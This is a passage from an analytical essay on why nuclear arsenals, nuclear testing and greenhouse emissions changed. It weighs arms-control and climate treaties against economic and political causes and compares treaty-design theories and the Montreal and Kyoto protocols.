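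The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) credits the 1991 initiatives with most of the cut in the American stockpile between 1990 and 1994. That is correct, but only by a small margin. The stockpile fell by 10,413 warheads in those four years, and nearly a quarter of that fall came before the initiatives could have had any effect. Handler's estimates put the reduction in short-range weapons at about 5,500 by 2001, which is 53 percent of the four-year fall if the United States had finished nearly all of that reduction by 1994.

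The Russian side of the calculation is much weaker because it rests on outside estimates. The date of the Russian cuts also depends on whether a warhead is counted as cut when it is retired or when it is dismantled. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates that about 12,300 retired Russian warheads were still waiting for dismantlement in 1996, compared with 2,500 American ones. Even American figures can be wrong. Bush's pledge covered 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but by 1997 the United States had dismantled 1,170 of them.

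The cuts made outside the treaties also depended partly on them. Bush took the missiles that START I would eliminate off alert and offered to scrap them early. Gorbachev promised to go 1,000 warheads below START I's ceiling. The INF Treaty probably explains some of the 7,200 warheads the Soviet stockpile lost between 1986 and 1991, because many of the missiles it abolished carried three warheads each.

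### Why the arsenals shrank

If Gorbachev's policy caused the cuts, they should have begun on the Soviet side soon after he took power in March 1985. The Soviet stockpile did stop growing in 1986. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, describes a Politburo meeting that year at which Gorbachev rejected a draft by senior military and diplomatic officials and adopted most of the changes his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wanted. Those officials faced the same economic conditions as Gorbachev, so a different leader might well have approved their draft.

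Gorbachev's reason was largely economic, though. According to Chernyaev's notes, he told the meeting that the Soviet Union would otherwise be drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength". Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material pressure, including changes in how the world economy organised production, had far more influence on Soviet policy than scholars who stress new ideas had thought. If they are right, cuts should have followed economic decline. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, examines an account in which the decline became plain only in the early 1980s, but the stockpile kept growing for several more years. Economic strain may have made a change of course likely without determining when it happened.

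Economic strain fits Russia's cuts in the 1990s better than the treaties do. Russia's deployed long-range warheads fell only from 10,271 to 9,568 between 1990 and 1994, then to 5,520 by 2001, as old missiles wore out and the government could not afford to replace them all. START I's deadline was also in 2001, so the timing is consistent with either cause. But Russia was 480 warheads below START I's ceiling, and by New START's first data exchange in 2011 it was already under that treaty's warhead limit too, so something besides the treaties was reducing the numbers.

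Soviet poverty cannot explain why a much richer United States also cut its arsenal. The simplest explanation is that it had more weapons than it could use. The American stockpile shrank by a quarter between 1967 and 1986, although no treaty limited warheads, because the military was retiring older types. Kristensen calculates that the Ford administration removed 1,956. If surplus drove the cuts, they should have been steepest after the weapons lost their purpose. Short-range weapons were meant to stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe, which became very unlikely when communist governments fell in Eastern Europe in late 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported in 1991 that strategists outside the government had questioned the need for these weapons since then. The annual American cut rose from 825 warheads in 1990 to 2,384 in 1991 and 5,300 in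 1992.

Warhead cuts nearly stopped from 1994 to 2001. Surplus does not explain this, since the extra warheads were no more useful in 1998 than in 2004. Arms control explains some of it. From late 1997, Congress barred the Pentagon from going below START I's force levels until START II took effect. START II never did, and Congress lifted the ban only in 2001. Kristensen describes something similar under Obama, who made further cuts conditional on Russian agreement. When Putin refused, the United States kept about a third more warheads deployed than it thought it needed. A negotiated limit can turn into a minimum, because each side keeps weapons it does not want so that it can trade them.

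The deepest cuts came in weapons that nobody inspected, which is evidence against the remaining explanation, that inspections and shared data gave each side the confidence to disarm. Inspections under the INF Treaty, which started in 1988, could still have built some of the goodwill behind the 1991 announcements. But accounts of Bush's decision mostly describe fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons, not confidence.

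Inspections affected how much each side could know and how willing Moscow was to continue making cuts. In 2001 George W. Bush wanted to cut long-range warheads by parallel declarations, as his father had done with short-range ones in 1991, but Putin insisted on a treaty. In 2013 Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering New START's ceiling to about 1,000 warheads. Sokov and Potter report that Moscow refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. They still judge the 1991 initiatives a success, because the cuts were deeper than any treaty's and survived later disputes.

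The most plausible reading is that the loss of a military purpose made large cuts possible, that Gorbachev and then the coup determined when the cuts happened, and that treaties secured and documented a minority of them. Much of this rests on American evidence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that few Soviet documents are available, so historians struggle to judge whether particular negotiations succeeded.

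### Why the leading powers stopped testing

A government can give up nuclear tests because it no longer needs them or because testing does it too much political damage. In 1963 the United States gave up only tests it could do without. Cameron writes that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate the partial ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

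Congress forced the end of American underground nuclear testing in the 1990s. It attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill, allowed at most 15 further tests, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Bush disliked the provision but signed the bill. President Clinton then extended the moratorium and never used the 15 tests. Many people instead credit computers, because weapons laboratories could use data from hundreds of explosions to simulate how an ageing warhead would behave. But the simulation programme came after the halt. The last American test took place in September 1992, Congress set up the programme to maintain warheads without testing in 1993, and the giant laser built for it, the National Ignition Facility, opened in 2009.

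Simulation mattered more for what happened next. In 1995 a panel of independent scientists advised the U.S. government that it could keep its weapons reliable without even very small tests, and Clinton committed the country to a complete test ban. The weapons laboratories, which had long resisted a ban, received billions of dollars for computers and experiments. This helps explain why no later president has resumed testing.

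Public pressure played the larger part in the Soviet Union. After tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a protest movement that drew large crowds, and the authorities cancelled most of that year's remaining tests. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, in the Arctic. Kazakhstan's president closed Semipalatinsk in August 1991, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium that October in his reply to Bush. He had also stopped testing unilaterally in August 1985, but resumed in February 1987 because the United States had kept testing. Britain used the American test site in Nevada, so the law Congress passed ended British tests too.

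France offers the best evidence that simulation helped end testing. When President Jacques Chirac resumed tests in 1995, he said one aim was to collect data that would let France do without them afterwards. He announced eight explosions and stopped after six, amid protests and boycotts of French goods. The nuclear powers had also agreed to complete a test ban by 1996, as part of the package that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1995. That deadline may have determined when France and China stopped, although each chose to test right up to it.

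Countries that had tested little had much more to gain from continuing, so their behaviour is a better test of the simulation explanation. China had far less data for simulations than the United States but stopped anyway, after completing tests that probably helped it build smaller warheads. India, which declared a moratorium after its tests of May 1998, is a stronger case. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior scientist on those tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had produced much less energy than India claimed. Other Indian officials disagreed, but if he was right, India had a strong technical reason to test again, and it has not done so. A new test would have risked renewed sanctions and, after 2008, the loss of access to foreign nuclear fuel and reactors, which India had won partly by promising not to test.

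North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so the political consequences of testing do not stop a government that is willing to accept them. For the leading powers, those consequences and the end of the Cold War explain the halt in testing better than computers, which mostly made the halt easier to maintain.

### What moved emissions

Russia and Ukraine had surplus Kyoto allowances because the baseline year was 1990, when Soviet heavy industry was still running. Over the next eight years, Russia's emissions fell by around 40 percent and Ukraine's by half or more, as subsidised factories closed, farms shrank and people used less energy. In December 1997, near the bottom of this slump, negotiators still set both countries' targets at the 1990 level. Kyoto could take effect only if industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 CO2 emissions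 ratified it. After the United States refused, only Russia could bring the total above that threshold, and it ratified in 2004.

The same collapse helped Germany, which absorbed East Germany in 1990 and shut many of its dirtiest plants. Britain benefited from a different coincidence. After it privatised its electricity industry, the new companies built gas power stations to replace coal because gas was cheaper. Both countries had already made a large part of the cuts Kyoto would require before governments agreed the targets.

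China pushed global emissions up. Its CO2 emissions from fossil fuels nearly tripled between 2000 and 2013, from about 3.5 billion to almost 10 billion tonnes, and accounted for more than half of the world's increase. After joining the World Trade Organization in December 2001, China rapidly built factories, cities and railways, powered mostly by coal. Its steel output grew from under 130 million tonnes to about 800 million over the same period. Kyoto could in principle have added to this by driving factories out of countries with targets, but the surge began around 2002 and the protocol took effect in 2005, so at most it added to growth already under way.

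Chinese emissions then stayed almost flat from 2013 to 2016. Construction slowed, and after severe smog in Beijing the government ordered cuts in coal burning to clean up the air. The plateau began two years before governments adopted the Paris Agreement and helps explain why global emissions were already slowing by then.

In the United States, the main cause of falling emissions was cheap gas. Drillers learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks shale rock to release gas, and the wholesale price of gas fell by about two-thirds between 2008 and 2012. Coal's share of American electricity fell from half in 2005 to about a sixth in 2023, while gas's share more than doubled. A gas power station emits roughly half as much CO2 as a coal one per unit of electricity, although leaks of methane, itself a strong greenhouse gas, cancel some of the gain. The government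 had supported early shale research from the 1970s, but its aim was to reduce dependence on imported energy. Wind power, state policies and rules on other pollutants also reduced coal use, and none of these changes required a Kyoto target.

### How far the agreements made solar power cheap

Solar panels are the hardest case to assign. Their price has fallen by about 20 percent each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled. After *n* doublings the price is therefore

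price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ.

Solar capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 100 gigawatts in 2012, between six and seven doublings. By the formula, panel prices should have fallen by roughly three-quarters, and they fell by at least that much. This match does not prove that buying panels made them cheaper, because falling prices also led people to buy more. But engineers can attribute part of the fall to larger factories, thinner silicon and less waste.

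Most of the buyers in those years lived in countries with Kyoto targets. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, and by 2010 it had over 40 percent of the world's solar capacity. Italy, Spain and Japan were also large markets. Chinese companies built their factories mainly to sell to Europe, and China created a big home market only after 2011. The timing is therefore consistent with Kyoto having contributed.

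The link is weak, however. Japan began its solar research programme in 1974 because of the oil crisis. Germany first required utilities to buy renewable electricity in a 1990 law, before the climate convention existed. Its 2000 law owed much to the Green Party, which had entered government two years earlier and wanted alternatives to nuclear power. Kyoto gave the law's supporters another argument and a national target to cite. The protocol's market for project credits did little for solar, since investors found cheaper cuts in industrial gases, dams and wind farms.

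The formula allows a rough estimate of Kyoto's effect on solar prices. If half the solar capacity of 2012 existed only because of Kyoto, then without it the world would have been one doubling behind and panels would have cost 25 percent more. If Kyoto accounted for three-quarters of the capacity, the world would have been two doublings behind and panels would have cost 56 percent more. Capacity was doubling about every two years, so the delays would have been about two and four years, or somewhat longer if higher prices had also slowed later growth. Even a generous estimate therefore suggests that Kyoto sped up the arrival of cheap solar power but did not create it. Because every country now buys solar panels, gaining those few years could still have prevented more emissions than the modest direct cuts that statistical studies look for.

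Falling solar panel prices influenced the Paris Agreement more than the agreement influenced prices. Panels had already become much cheaper by 2015, which made it easier for governments to promise emissions cuts.

### The Soviet collapse in both records

People usually measure arms control from the warhead peak of 1986 and the climate regime from 1990, when Soviet warheads and emissions, respectively, were near their maximum. The Soviet Union and Russia account for about two-thirds of the cut in the two superpowers' stockpiles since the start of the 1990s. The world's fossil CO2 emissions grew by roughly 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s, but growth would have been nearer 1.7 percent if the former Soviet republics had kept emitting at their 1990 level. Industrialised countries as a group met the climate convention's aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000, although emissions had risen in most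 Western members.

The Soviet collapse could also have made the nuclear record much worse. It left long-range nuclear missiles or bombers in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia, and Ukraine had more warheads on its soil than Britain, France and China combined. The governments were able to build on an existing treaty, START I. In May 1992 the three states agreed to join it and send their warheads to Russia, and diplomats spent two more years adapting the two-country treaty for five countries. Ukraine held out for security assurances and compensation, and the United States paid to destroy many of the launchers. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

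## Theories of why some problems get strong agreements

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this but doubt that it shows treaties work. They imagine a school board member who has cut her district's music budget. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

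### A cap of 100 and a cap of 70

Suppose two rival states each plan to have 100 weapons. A treaty that caps both at 100 will get perfect compliance without inspectors or penalties, but it will change nothing. A cap of 70 may leave both states better off than no treaty, but each would do better still if it kept 100 while the other obeyed.

A simplified version of the model in Downs and colleagues shows how large the penalty has to be. Say that a state gains 1 point a year for each weapon its rival gives up, and loses 0.01*x*² points a year for giving up *x* weapons of its own. It loses almost nothing on the first few, because it was close to the number it wanted, and more on each further one. Under a cap of 70, the state gains 30 points from the rival's cut and loses 9 from its own, so the treaty is worth 21 points a year to it. A state that cheats for a year avoids losing the 9 points.

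If the rival notices, it goes back to 100 weapons for *T* years, and the cheat loses the value of the treaty for that long. Cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ p × v × (d + d² + … + dᵀ),

where g is the gain from a year of cheating, p is the chance that the rival notices, v is the yearly value of the treaty, and d is how much a point next year counts compared with a point now. The table sets d at 0.95.

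| Cap | Treaty's yearly value | Gain from a year's cheating | Years of collapse needed if the rival always notices | If it notices 1 time in 4 | If it notices 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 70 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 5 | no length is enough |

Lowering the cap from 90 to 50 less than triples the value of the treaty but makes the gain from cheating 25 times as large. Deeper treaties therefore need heavier penalties or better monitoring, and one can partly replace the other. The penalty has to at least equal what the cheater gained, but it does not have to match the harm done to its rival.

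Downs and colleagues give a similar example with tariffs, in which two countries would each charge 100 percent without a treaty. To enforce a 5 percent cut, each has to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can enforce a cut of at most 37.19 percent.

They argue that most of the arms treaties demanded little. SALT II, for example, allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with several warheads by 1985, and a 50 to 70 percent increase in total weapons. The INF Treaty and START I are harder for them to explain, because both required large cuts and neither had formal penalties. They answer that the Soviet system, whose plans would be the baseline for measuring those cuts, no longer existed. Measuring START I against those plans, they say, would be like crediting NATO with the whole difference between Germany's behaviour during the Second World War and after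 it. The evidence that Russia could not afford its old arsenal supports them. But the same answer could explain away any deep treaty that worked without penalties, which makes the theory hard to refute.

A penalty also has to be believable, which is harder when the treaty's collapse hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, as it does in the example. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That reluctance has limits, since the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a banned Russian missile.

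### Breaches that nobody planned

Downs and colleagues were writing against a school of thought that considers punishment mostly the wrong tool. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments rarely decide to break a treaty, because officials spend years fitting it to their country's interests and bureaucracies then follow it as a matter of routine. They also doubt that anyone can measure how often states comply. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record.

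In their view, most breaches have one of three causes. The first is ambiguous wording. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably allowed. The second is lack of capacity. Any government can refrain from testing bombs in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide requires laws, trained officials and the cooperation of power companies and drivers. The third is time, since a new policy can take years to change an economy. Clearer rules, technical help and regular reporting would deal with all three better than sanctions.

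This explanation fits environmental treaties better than arms treaties, and it doesn't fit every environmental treaty. Canada's Kyoto target was clear and Canada was rich, yet it withdrew rather than pay for missing the target. The Soviet Union built its next radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and Chayes and Chayes themselves treat it as a real violation. They report a suspicion that the American failure to react to the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union, which is a point in favour of enforcement. Downs and colleagues add the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, under which a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, an excess that unclear wording does not explain.

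The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. Chayes and Chayes write that governments may settle for a looser agreement when they doubt that others will comply, which is nearly the selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe. They also note that members of the whaling convention obeyed quotas that were too high to keep the whale population from crashing. The camps disagree about what happens after a loose start. Chayes and Chayes think it can lead to more serious efforts, while Downs and colleagues expect progress to stall unless penalties grow along with the demands, as they did when governments created the World Trade Organization and made retaliation against violators nearly automatic.

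The Paris Agreement is based on the first view. UNEP's estimate of warming under countries' pledges was lower in 2026 than in 2015, which is some support for that view, although cheaper solar panels would probably have lowered the estimate anyway.

### Many members or large promises

Either country in a two-country treaty can threaten to end it, but that threat is much weaker in a treaty among 200 countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so it lasts only if every member prefers staying to leaving.

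In a simple example with twenty countries, cutting emissions costs a country 10 and gives each of the twenty, including itself, a benefit of 4. No country cuts alone, because it would lose 6. If all twenty cut, each would gain 70. Three countries can make a treaty that lasts, since each gets 12 for a cost of 10, and if one left, the other two would stop cutting. But a fourth member would be better off leaving, because the other three would carry on without it, so it would save 10 and lose only 4. Cooperation therefore stops at three countries.

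Now suppose the benefit to each country is only 0.6. Cutting is then worthwhile only if at least seventeen countries do it, so a treaty of seventeen lasts, but each member gains just 0.2. Even if all twenty cut, each would gain only 2. The large treaty therefore forms when countries have little to gain from cooperating. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 is a small number for others.

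Negotiators can also attract more members by asking less of each. The usual summary of Barrett's prediction, as in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, is that environmental agreements are either broad and shallow or narrow and deep. The Paris Agreement is broad and shallow, with almost every country as a member and no penalties. The NPT fits less neatly because, although it is broad, it required little of the many members that never wanted a bomb but a great deal of the few that did.

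Barrett's solution is to change the payoffs. The ozone treaty did so by restricting trade with non-members and paying poorer countries to take part. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how these measures brought in India in 1992. The Paris Agreement offers countries no comparable reason to change course.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Barrett's argument does not explain why rivals so rarely agree to arm less when both would save money. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. A country can remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries refuse because inspectors who can prove compliance also learn things that would help an attacker.

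In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out discounting, the first state keeps the deal if

(q + t(1 − q)) × R ≥ q × G − k.

Here q is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that monitors catch one that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward the state would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of the programme. The state also loses its reward if the programme succeeds, because the other side then sees the weapons.

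Take q = 0.1, R = 20, G = 100 and k = 2. The right side is 8, so the inspecting state needs monitors to catch at least one programme in three. But access also has an upper limit, above which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If monitors can catch only one programme in four within that limit, no deal is possible, although both sides would prefer one.

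The terms of a deal affect the minimum share of secret programmes that monitors must catch. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons matter less to a state that already has 100. If the higher limit lowers G to 60, monitors need to catch only one programme in nine.

Their clearest case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The US government mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Inspections that were safer for Saddam may still not have produced a deal, since the United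 States was also trying to overthrow him.

Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force between the world wars for a similar reason. Ministers feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that Britain could not keep its promise to defend the French. Aircraft posed a further problem because factories making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this overlap between civilian and military technology as an obstacle to arms control in its own right.

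Large warships were easier to limit because spies could see them being built. Coe and Vaynman count the naval treaties as a success, whereas Downs and colleagues count them as a case of serious cheating. Both can be right, because the cheating was on weight. Spies could count battleships but could not tell whether a cruiser was 20 percent over the weight limit.

Satellites could verify the SALT limits on missile silos. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so verifying that treaty required inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

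That solution came after relations had begun to improve, and better inspection methods may have mattered less than the political change. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before its technical terms matter. In her later book, Vaynman argues that a state does not bother to negotiate when it is sure its rival will cheat. If a change in the rival's domestic politics makes the state less sure, it may risk a deal, but only with heavy monitoring. If she is right, treaties with strong inspections tend to appear just when a rival is changing for other reasons, as the Soviet Union was in 1987, and those reasons may also lead it to reduce its arsenal.

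### Winners and losers at home

Barrett's model treats each country as a single player. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that this is the wrong starting point for climate policy. Cutting emissions hurts coal miners, oil companies and the towns that depend on them, and helps others, such as makers of wind turbines. On this account, a government's policy depends mainly on which side is winning at home. Aklin and Mildenberger examined statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found the evidence for free-riding weaker than the theory's influence would suggest.

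If free-riding were the main obstacle, they argue, governments would match one another's efforts and do little without a treaty to stop others from free-riding. But Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power in 2000, five years before Kyoto took effect. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under the same president, although its share of the damage from climate change did not depend on who was in office.

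Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute this reading of the theory, and the twenty-country example suggests why. A country that cuts alone pays 10 and gets 4 whatever the others do, so under the theory it has no reason to match their cuts outside a treaty. If cutting also brought the country cleaner air worth another 7, it would cut without any treaty. Countries can therefore still be free-riding when they don't match each other's cuts, or when some cut without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger's account still better explains why policy in one country reverses after an election.

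The two explanations imply different treaty designs. Penalties address free-riding, but if the obstacle is domestic, a treaty would probably do more by giving money or markets to the groups that support it, or by compensating those that lose. Something similar happened in the United States, where the government gave new funding to the weapons laboratories that had opposed a ban on nuclear testing.

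### Designs that follow the problem

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, describes how countries fit the design of a treaty to the problem. They tend to include monitoring and sanctions when members will be tempted to cheat. When the harm flows one way, as from a country upstream to one downstream, they tend to pay the polluter to stop. They give poor members financial help and set up scientific committees when the science is uncertain. They may ban an activity when there are affordable substitutes and otherwise only slow its growth.

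The same features of a problem also affect how well the treaty works. Suppose there are 200 treaties, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. Inspections have no effect on whether a treaty succeeds, and 90 percent of the treaties on easy problems succeed, compared with 20 percent of those on hard ones. Governments accept inspections in 80 percent of the easy cases and only 10 percent of the hard ones.

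| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inspections | 72 of 80 succeed | 2 of 10 succeed | 74 of 90 (82%) |
| Without inspections | 18 of 20 succeed | 18 of 90 succeed | 36 of 110 (33%) |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that inspections more than double the success rate. The opposite bias is also possible. If governments add penalties mainly where the temptation to cheat is strong, as Downs and colleagues expect, treaties with penalties will face harder problems, and the penalties will look less useful than they are.

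Mitchell thinks a problem does not completely determine a treaty's design, because negotiators facing similar problems make different choices. If the problem did, the design would have no effect of its own. He suggests comparing treaties on nearly the same problem, such as the eight that manage tuna fishing on the high seas. States have tried quotas, minimum fish sizes and closed seasons in such treaties, so researchers can study which worked better. If every treaty on a problem shares a feature, the problem probably led to it, so its presence in a successful treaty is weak evidence that it would help elsewhere.

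New START shows how hard it is to meet this standard. Its warhead limit did constrain Russia at one point, because Russia had to reduce its count before the 2018 deadline. To credit the inspections, one would need to compare New START with a treaty between the same two countries that had no inspections. The 2002 treaty comes closest because it had no inspection rules of its own, but START I's inspections continued alongside it until 2009.

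## Comparisons that separate design from problem

The tuna treaties Mitchell studies make a good comparison because they manage much the same fish under different rules. No nuclear or climate treaties compare as neatly, but in several pairs either the rules or the problem stayed roughly the same. If similar rules give very different results on two problems, the rules can't have been enough by themselves. The rules probably mattered little if results on one problem were similar under different rules. But treaties seldom differ in only one respect. Two treaties on the same problem are usually years apart, and governments fit the rules to the problem, as Mitchell points out.

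### Ozone and climate under similar rules

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments signed a framework convention without limits in Vienna in 1985, then added binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol required rich countries to cut first, gave poorer ones ten more years, and has panels of scientists reassess the problem at least every four years. Governments later took much the same approach to greenhouse gases, adding binding cuts to a framework convention at Kyoto a decade after Montreal.

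The two problems also look alike. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) lists seven similarities. For example, the gases stay in the air for a very long time, rich countries emitted most of them, and no country can solve either problem alone.

The results have been very different. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. The concentration of CO2, by contrast, has risen by a fifth since 1992. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs last for more than a century. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that the chlorine entering the upper atmosphere fell by 11.5 percent between its peak in 1993 and 2020, while bromine, which also destroys ozone, fell by 14.5 percent from its peak in 1999. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery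 trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica, where the damage is worst, have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. More ozone disappeared over Antarctica in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes this to weather and still considers the recovery on track.

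| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the gases | About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs | Nearly every power station, vehicle, factory and farm |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within about ten years, at modest cost | No cheap replacement for coal, oil and gas in 1997 |
| Trade penalties | Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members | None |
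| Payments to poorer states | A fund that covers their extra costs | Sales of project credits |

The first two rows describe the problem, while the last two describe choices negotiators made. The contrast therefore can't show that the problem alone decided the outcome.

Sunstein nonetheless thinks the problem, as American officials saw it, mattered most. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut anything, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The agency gave a lot of weight to Americans not yet born, but even benefits fifty times smaller would have exceeded the costs. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the United States would pay about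 $325 billion and gain about $12 billion. Sunstein concludes that free-riding was never the main obstacle to the ozone treaty, because the United States had good reason to act alone.

Magraw (2008), who ran an environmental law centre in Washington, replied that nobody can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change. That is a reasonable objection to using cost-benefit figures to decide what a country should do, but Sunstein's argument depends only on officials having believed them. The Senate behaved as if it did, approving the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988 and voting 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a treaty like Kyoto. Magraw also points out that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than causes ozone depletion, which is another reason to think the two problems differed.

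But the cost of substitutes was partly a result of regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, dropped its research on alternatives around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. Companies found cheap substitutes because they expected to need them. A study that treats low costs as a fixed feature of the ozone problem therefore underestimates the effect of the rules.

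### Why trade penalties and payments worked for ozone

The ban on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join, and members hardly ever had to apply it because every country eventually did. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how a similar threat worked in a dispute over steel. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to start less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

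Kyoto's negotiators could have included trade penalties too, so leaving them out was a failure of design. But such penalties would have been much harder to use for carbon than for CFCs. A customs officer can stop a shipment of CFCs, whereas almost every traded product causes some carbon emissions. Even identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending on how their factories got electricity. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to force countries into a climate treaty would be credible or legitimate.

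Payments to poorer countries also depend on the size of the problem. In November 2026 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed on $695 million for their fund for 2027 to 2029, or about $230 million a year, with nearly half of the total left over from earlier years. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate action, more than 400 times as much. They passed that goal in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), an unadopted draft from the Antalya talks. Copying the ozone fund for climate change would mean covering poorer countries' full extra costs, which would take far more than $100 billion.

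Money and trade restrictions changed the behaviour of one large country, Russia. In 1995 it told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its CFC exports and arranged foreign money to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Canada faced no trade restrictions and received no such money when it gave up on its Kyoto target.

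### Two comparisons inside the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol restricts most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals but exempts feedstocks, which factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments allowed the exemption because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of feedstock production would escape into the air and that production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that emissions are about seven times higher than assumed.

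The controlled uses nearly disappeared over the same decades. Since many of the chemicals are the same, the rules probably caused much of the difference. The test is imperfect, because a feedstock can be harder to replace than a refrigerant, and negotiators might have exempted feedstocks for that reason.

The other comparison involves HFCs, refrigerants that the Kigali Amendment brought under the Montreal Protocol although they do almost no harm to ozone. In 2008, Barrett had proposed splitting the climate problem into separate agreements for individual gases and sectors, each enforced in the way that suited it. The HFC amendment fits that proposal. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members met their initial targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Fossil CO2 emissions, by contrast, were still rising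 in 2025.

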